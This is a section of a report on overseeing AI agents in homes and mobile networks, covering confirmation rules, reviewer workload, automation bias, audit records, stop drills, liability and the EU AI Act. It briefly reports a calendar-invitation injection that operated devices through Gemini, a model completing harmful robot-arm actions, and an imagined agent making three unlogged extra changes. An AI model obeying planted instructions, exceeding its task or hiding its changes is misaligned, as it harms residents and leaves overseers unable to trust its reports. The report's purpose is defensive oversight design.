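The same distinction between ordinary control and safety works in a home. One way to sort actions is:

| Group | In a home | In a fleet or factory |
|---|---|---|
| May run alone | Dim a lamp; set the heating between 17 and 22°C; switch off an unattended stove | Read a meter; draft a maintenance plan |
| Needs confirmation | Unlock a door; turn on an oven; switch off a freezer; create a repeating automation | Start the next stage of an update; cut off a customer's electricity; restart a pump |
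| Belongs to a fixed safety device | Boiler temperature cut-out; gas flame sensor; smoke alarm | Emergency stop; pressure relief valve; motor overheating cut-out |

Whether an agent needs confirmation should often depend more on whether it is turning a device on or off than on which device it is. In one HomeLoop task, an overheated pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm unless the agent switches off the stove first. A resident who is out may not answer a message in time, so the agent should be able to turn the stove off without asking, but should need confirmation to turn it on. Turning a device off isn't always safe, however. Switching off a freezer spoils food, and switching off the heating in a hard frost can burst pipes.

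Actions that run on their own still need carefully written, fixed limits. The home simulated by Li and colleagues has ten rules that a simple program can check, such as closing the window when everyone is away. As worded, one rule requires the heater to be off when the room is warm and nobody is home. The formula for this rule turns the heater off if either condition is true, so an empty house would have no heating in midwinter. People who write such rules should test them on a few extreme cases, including a cold, empty house.

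An agent should have no tool that can silence, reset or adjust a fixed safety device, although it may read the device's status. A model's willingness to refuse dangerous requests is no substitute for this restriction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, controlled a real robot arm. The model did not refuse in any of the 15 hazardous trials and completed the harmful action in four.

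For the middle group, a confirmation should name the device, the room and the effect, for example "Unlock the front door now? Nobody is home." It should come through a channel that identifies the person, such as an unlocked phone, because the instruction may not have come from the resident. This happened when a calendar invitation operated devices through Gemini, and it can happen with speech too. *PromptShield Home* (2026), a pilot test of 19 recorded scenes, includes seven in which people say things that aren't addressed to the agent. Not acting is the right response in 14 of the test's 17 scored decisions, so an agent that never did anything would get 82% of them right. The researchers therefore score safety and usefulness separately.

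The person who confirms an action may also not be the person it puts at risk. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, notes that safety tests generally cover harm to the user who gives the instruction but not to others affected by it. One resident could approve turning off the heating while a grandparent is asleep upstairs. For actions that affect heat, water, locks or medical devices, the household could decide in advance whose agreement the agent needs.

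A confirmation should also expire. Suppose a resident approves unlocking the front door at 6 p.m. for a visitor, but the lock has lost its connection. If the server keeps the command until the lock reconnects at 11 p.m., the door will unlock while everyone is asleep. The server should delete the command after a minute or two and tell the resident that the door is still locked.

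## Deciding what people approve, watch and answer for

A resident can reasonably approve a request to unlock a door, but a network agent may propose thousands of changes an hour, too many for a person to check each one. The operator therefore has to decide which changes a person reviews before they run, and who is responsible for the rest.

Operators can oversee an agent in three ways. Under approval, a person accepts or rejects each action before it runs. Under exception handling, the agent carries out routine actions and passes unusual ones to a person. Under policy control, a person sets the goals and limits, reads summaries of the results, and can stop the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls these "in the loop", "on the loop" and "over the loop", and notes that policy control works at large scale but is slow to reveal harm to individuals.

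The choice depends on three of each tool's existing ratings: reversibility, scope of effect and time available to decide. The entries below are judgments for an ordinary mobile network.

| Action | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start the next stage of a firmware update | Approval | Hard to undo, and it can wait |
| Make a planned change to the core network's configuration | Approval by two people | Could affect millions of users |
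| Switch off a cell to save energy | Approval | Could block an emergency call, and it can wait |
| Tilt an antenna within set limits | Exception handling | Easy to undo, and it affects few cells |
| Move capacity between slices in a surge, within set limits | Policy control | Too urgent for approval, but quick to undo |

None of these arrangements works for an action that is urgent, affects millions of people and is hard to undo. Nobody has time to approve it, and anyone who stops the agent will do so too late to prevent the harm. Engineers can approve one fixed response in advance, such as moving traffic to a standby site, and let the agent trigger only that. If they haven't approved one, the agent shouldn't have a tool that can take the action.

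Requiring approval can also slow recovery when a network is already failing. T-Mobile's software adjusts antennas automatically to cover gaps when nearby sites go down. According to Reuters' *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away*, the company says this restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour during a winter storm in January 2026. The article gives no comparison with manual repair, but waiting for someone to approve each adjustment would presumably have taken longer. T-Mobile calls the system a self-organising network, and nothing in the article suggests that an LLM runs it.

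### Seventeen reviewers

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 proposals an hour and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

2,000 × 30 s = 60,000 s, or 16.7 hours of work every hour

The operator therefore needs 17 reviewers on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours and one employee works perhaps 35 of them, so the operator must employ about 80 reviewers.

Even with 17 reviewers, proposals would have to wait, because they arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and review times vary, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 80 s with 17 reviewers and 3 s with 20. A signal reading that expires after 2 s would be too old in both cases, so the tool has to repeat its execution check after approval.

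Thirty seconds is enough to read a proposal, but not to compare it with other data. At three minutes per proposal, the same load would require 100 reviewers.

Exception handling needs far fewer people. If the agent sends 2% of its proposals to reviewers, they receive 40 cases an hour, and at five minutes each the operator needs four reviewers. But exceptions tend to occur together. If a storm made a fifth of the proposals unusual, there would be 400 cases an hour and the operator would need 34 reviewers, just when its engineers were busiest. The agent therefore needs a safe default for cases that nobody reviews in time.

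### How much review is necessary?

In a July 2026 draft for a research group associated with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Cui and colleagues treat human review as necessary before a change reaches a live network. One reason they give is that the agent's data may omit things engineers know, such as planned maintenance or an exception agreed with one customer.

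In the draft's process, the reviewer compares the proposed change with the operator's goals, checks it against regulations and company policy, looks for security problems, and corrects mistakes. The reviewer then approves, rejects, modifies or defers it. The draft is a discussion document, not a standard, and it lists as an open question how to keep this review from becoming a formality.

TM Forum wants people to set policy and review exceptions, because nobody can follow thousands of decisions made at machine speed. Oguz Sunay, Nokia's technology chief for AI and autonomous networks, similarly told Fierce Network that human judgment belongs "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision". Nokia sells network automation, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the staffing figures support it.

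Cui and colleagues insist on human approval as the final authority only for high-impact changes, and Nokia would also keep an approval layer, so the two sides differ mainly over routine changes. TM Forum and Nokia have the better case there, because a reviewer with 30 seconds can't carry out the four steps that Cui and colleagues describe.

Their point about missing knowledge is still valid, and an operator can use approval to collect that knowledge. Suppose an engineer rejects a switch-off because a neighbouring cell is due for maintenance. The team can then connect the maintenance calendar to the execution check. Once several months of rejections reveal no new reasons of this kind, the operator has decent grounds to move that type of action to exception handling.

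Many practitioners remain cautious. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor companies for cyberattacks, found that most valued LLMs for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. AT&T's technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that handing whole networks over to AI is "years away" because people still have to solve complex problems. AT&T does let software make some repairs automatically.

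### Why reviewers approve wrong proposals

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

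| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The earlier calculation of missed errors assumed that a reviewer catches 90% of wrong changes. If network reviewers did only as well as the most experienced radiologists, and 1% of the 2,000 hourly proposals were wrong, about 11 of the 20 wrong changes would go through each hour.

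This is only a rough guide, because reading a mammogram is different from reading a configuration change, and a usable agent would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge unfamiliar cases. When experts doing realistic work did show the bias, it was much weaker. Network engineers may therefore do better than the table suggests, although the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task.

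Effort also affects whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Many approval screens have this problem, because approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort.

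A more reliable agent can make its reviewers less careful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people were more likely to stop monitoring properly when the automation rarely failed. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, but reviewers then catch only 50% of its errors instead of 90%. In 2,000 proposals, the agent makes 4 errors instead of 40, but reviewers still miss 2, compared with 4 before.

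There is little evidence from network operations. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) gave 105 engineers a GPT-4.1 assistant to use while building and running a large exhibition network in Tokyo. The assistant could query equipment, but the researchers had disabled its ability to change configurations. The engineers rated about a tenth of its answers, and 68.1% of those ratings were positive. Specialists who received only slides about the assistant instead of an in-person explanation tended to ask for things it couldn't do, and 43.8% of their ratings were positive.

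That difference rests on only 32 ratings from the specialists, but it suggests that reviewers need to learn an agent's limits before they start. The study didn't test how often engineers accepted wrong answers, so it doesn't measure automation bias. Nobody appears to have published such a test with engineers who review a network agent's changes.

### Taking over late

Exception handling and policy control rely on people to step in when the agent fails. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 204 students did this in simulated air traffic control. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft on converging paths, and the student decided whether to redirect them. For the other half, the software redirected aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students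 had to notice and resolve.

Students whose software acted for them took 12.1 s longer to resolve the missed conflicts. The share of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ measurably between the two versions. A 12 s delay is dangerous between aircraft and could matter for a slice that carries ambulance traffic in a surge, but it would hardly matter for an antenna tilt.

Students were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each point, on a ten-point scale, that their workload rose above their own average. Network engineers are likely to face their heaviest workload during an incident, when agents also hand over the most cases. But students in a laboratory are an imperfect substitute for engineers, and the experiment did not reproduce several of the team's earlier findings about trust and fatigue.

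The students had practised resolving conflicts by hand that same day, so lost skill didn't cause their delay. An engineer who hadn't repaired a router by hand for two years might well be slower. Mpirical's *Who's Watching the Network?* asks whether anyone will still understand a highly automated network well enough to fix it. Mpirical, which sells training courses, offers an argument but no measurements. No experiment seems to have tracked this loss of skill among network engineers.

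The concern is still plausible. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes a known problem in which people who only supervise automation struggle to diagnose a failure and choose a response. Mpirical also cites a TM Forum estimate that a fully automated operations centre could save 300,000 to 500,000 hours of work a year in a network with 60 million subscribers. Engineers would lose the practice they get from that work. If an operator saved 400,000 hours a year and used 2% of them for drills without the agent, its staff would get 8,000 hours of practice a year.

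### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose that at 1:10 a.m. an agent proposes to switch off cell 214 until 5 a.m. because its load is only 3%. The agent expects the phones there to move to cell 215. It gives the proposal a confidence score of 95 out of 100. (All details of this example are assumptions.)

Cui and colleagues would attach such a score to every proposal, but they warn that a score alone isn't enough. It may be wrong for the same reason as the proposal, because a model that relies on a false reading will also be confident in the result. The score also doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do. A proposal with a 1% chance of cutting off 100,000 users has an expected loss of 1,000 connections. One with a 10% chance of cutting off 50 users has an expected loss of five, so it is much safer despite its lower confidence.

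The score may not be a probability. An operator can check this against its own records. If engineers later reversed 30 of 200 changes that scored around 95, then a score of 95 corresponds to at most an 85% chance that the change was right.

To judge the switch-off properly, the reviewer needs to see:

- the exact command, with the old and new settings and how long the change will last
- the readings behind it, with their sources and ages, and a measurement from another source
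- the number of users at risk, and whether anyone could lose emergency calls
- planned work and customer exceptions in the area
- the likely result of doing nothing
- the way to undo the change, and how long that takes

Cui and colleagues usefully suggest showing reviewers the likely result of doing nothing. Leaving cell 214 on for the almost four hours in question would mean forgoing a saving of about 2 kWh, or 40 cents' worth of electricity, at the rate estimated earlier for a 5G cell (532 Wh an hour). A reviewer who sees that figure next to a possible loss of coverage has good reason to ask questions.

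Reviewers can also study the readings and record their own decision before the screen shows them the agent's proposal. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which this reduced over-reliance on AI, although people preferred designs that didn't require it. Deciding first also takes longer, so it makes most sense for a small number of risky changes, such as those to the core network.

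### Testing the review with planted errors

An operator can add known errors to its reviewers' queue to measure whether they catch mistakes, much as Dratsch and colleagues did with the radiologists.

1. Engineers who don't review proposals write the errors. They should include wrong units, old readings, the wrong cell and a clash with planned maintenance.
2. The software mixes these proposals with real ones and marks them in a way that reviewers can't see. The tool that executes commands refuses anything with the mark, so an approved error does no harm.
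3. The test runs on quiet nights and in busy hours, since workload may affect the result.
4. The operator counts how many planted errors the reviewers catch and how many good proposals they reject. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless.

If reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 80%. It may also be lower in ordinary work. If planting errors raises the share of wrong proposals from one in 1,000 to one in 50, reviewers will see errors more often and probably look harder.

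A poor result is a reason to reduce the reviewers' workload, improve the approval screen or narrow the agent's permissions. Punishing individual reviewers would probably lead them to reject anything unfamiliar. Short decision times are also a useful warning, because if most approvals take four seconds, the reviewers aren't comparing readings.

### An audit record, field by field

Suppose the engineer on duty approves the switch-off of cell 214. At 1:30, another team takes cell 215 out of service for planned work, and 55 phones lose their connection. An audit record lets an investigator find out why. Cui and colleagues call for a record of the inputs, the agent's identity, the time, the risk level, the operator's decision, the type of operation and the command that finally ran. This version adds several fields:

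| Field | Entry for cell 214 |
|---|---|
| Times | Reading 1:09:50; proposal 1:10:04; approval 1:10:26; execution 1:10:31 |
| Agent | Account "energy-night", with the versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| Goal and who set it | Save energy overnight; network planning team |
| Inputs | Cell 214 load 3%; cell 215 on; source and age of each reading |
| Proposed command | Switch off cell 214 until 5:00 |
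| Agent's reason and confidence | Load below the 25% limit; 95 |
| Checks | Format, load and neighbour's status passed; no check of planned work |
| Risk level | Medium |
| What the reviewer saw | Load and neighbour's status; no maintenance calendar |
| Reviewer and decision | Engineer on duty; approved after 6 s |
| Executed command | Configuration update; cell 214 from on to off |
| Outcome | Phones connected in both cells: 64 at 1:10, 9 at 1:31 |
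| Reversal | Cell 214 back on at 2:05, by the monitoring team |

The investigator starts with the outcome. The number of phones fell at 1:31, not 1:10, so the switch-off alone didn't cause the loss. The configuration history for cell 215 shows that the maintenance team switched it off at 1:30. The agent's readings were correct and recent, and its command matched its goal. The check tested whether cell 215 was on, but not whether it would stay on. The engineer approved the command in six seconds, but the screen didn't show the maintenance calendar, so a longer look might not have helped. The repair is to connect the calendar to both the check and the screen.

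The sample data model in the draft would not support this conclusion. It has fields for the task, the proposed configuration, the confidence score, the operator, the decision, any modified configuration and the time. The investigator would learn from these only that an engineer had approved a switch-off with a confidence score of 95, and would probably blame the engineer. The sample also has no field for the risk level, although the draft requires one, and no way to record that an operator deferred a decision.

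Software outside the agent should record what the agent does and keep that record where the agent can't alter it. If an agent also keeps its own notes, as Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian does, the operator should compare them with the equipment's configuration history. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an executive at the equipment maker Extreme Networks imagines an agent that fixes a fault overnight but also makes three other changes. The engineer who reads the agent's log in the morning sees only the repair. Operators should also be cautious about the reason an agent gives for a command, because the model generated it and it may not reflect what led to the command.

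Few operators seem to have records of this quality. In a survey of 130 operators by TM Forum (2026) and IBM, 72% considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it.

### Testing the stop command

Under policy control, the ability to stop the agent is the main protection against a mistake in progress, so an operator should test it before relying on it. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes a drill in which an agent carries out several harmless simulated changes and an authorised employee withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently that queued changes didn't run, that the agent's credentials no longer work, that tasks it had passed to other agents ended, and that the logs recorded all this.

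The procedure comes from an opinion article, but it takes little effort and addresses a weakness, because closing the agent's window doesn't cancel a command already waiting in another system. The drill should also measure how long the stop takes. If an agent makes 2,000 changes an hour and the stop takes three minutes, another 100 changes will run.

A person also has to know when to stop the agent. TM Forum suggests watching for an agent that uses a tool it has never needed, looks for information outside its task, acquires credentials or suddenly becomes much more active. Software can watch for these signs and suspend the agent automatically, which matters when nobody is checking each action.

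### Who pays and who reports

Fierce Network asked Nokia and Ericsson who is liable when an AI's change causes an outage. Both said it depends on the design of the deployment, the commercial agreement, the authority given to the agent, the applicable law and the facts of the incident. This is probably accurate, but it leaves the operator to settle the question in its contracts. If an outage cost $40 million, as Optus's did, and the contract capped the supplier's liability at an annual fee of $2 million, the operator would bear the other $38 million.

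The contract should therefore state who may change the model, who must repeat the tests afterwards and how quickly the supplier must hand over its logs. Otherwise the operator may be unable to show whether the limits it set or the supplier's update caused the outage.

Inside the company, responsibility should go to people who could have changed the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this condition tracing, which means that the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The engineer who approved switching off cell 214 had influence but lacked the maintenance calendar. The manager who chose what the screen would show had more control over the result.

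Duties to report outages generally depend on the outage's effect, not on whether a person or an agent made the change. The Federal Communications Commission requires American operators to notify it within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, then send an initial report within three days and a final one within 30 days. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law that also covers failures of availability, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

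An operator that needs a week to find out which agent made a change would miss the early deadlines or report the incident without giving a cause. But many mistakes are too small to require a report. The loss of coverage around cell 214 came to about 1,900 user-minutes, far below the American threshold, so the only record of it would be the operator's own.

Other regulators have so far stated only principles. Anil Kumar Lahoti, who chairs India's telecom regulator, said in September 2026 that automation should "not obscure accountability", according to Business Standard's *Trai calls for human oversight, safeguards as AI reshapes telecom* (2026). He called for human oversight, auditable records and the ability to intervene, but announced no specific rules.

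### Which network agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. Controlling such a network doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk, because the agent must also be a safety component.

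The Act defines a safety component as one that has a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Its introductory text is narrower, describing systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself but aren't needed for the infrastructure to work. It gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example and excludes components used solely for cyber security.

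The following classification is an interpretation, since no court appears to have ruled on a network agent:

| Agent | High-risk under this entry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers engineers' questions about faults | Probably not | It has no safety function |
| Tunes antennas to increase data rates | Probably not | It improves performance |
| Only detects cyberattacks | No | The introductory text excludes it |
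| Controls fire alarms at a data centre | Yes | It matches the Act's example |
| Switches off cells to save energy | Unclear | It has no safety function, but an error could block emergency calls |
| Keeps emergency calls working when cells fail | Unclear, perhaps yes | It protects people, but also does ordinary network work |

An operator whose agent can affect emergency calls should get legal advice on whether the agent is high-risk and write down the reasoning behind the answer. Annex III also covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, so a company that lets an agent disconnect meters has to ask the same question. Household products come under different parts of the Act. A boiler's safety control, for instance, may be high-risk because of EU product law.

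Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the way people use it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so a system could comply if people handled only the exceptions or set the policies it follows. An approval button might not be enough if reviewers had six seconds for each proposal and couldn't see the relevant facts.

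Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, the date TM Forum gave when it announced its survey in June 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical digital infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product law.

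If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties start, they generally apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's model or giving the agent a new tool could count as such a change, so an operator should record the agent's exact configuration on the date the duties start.
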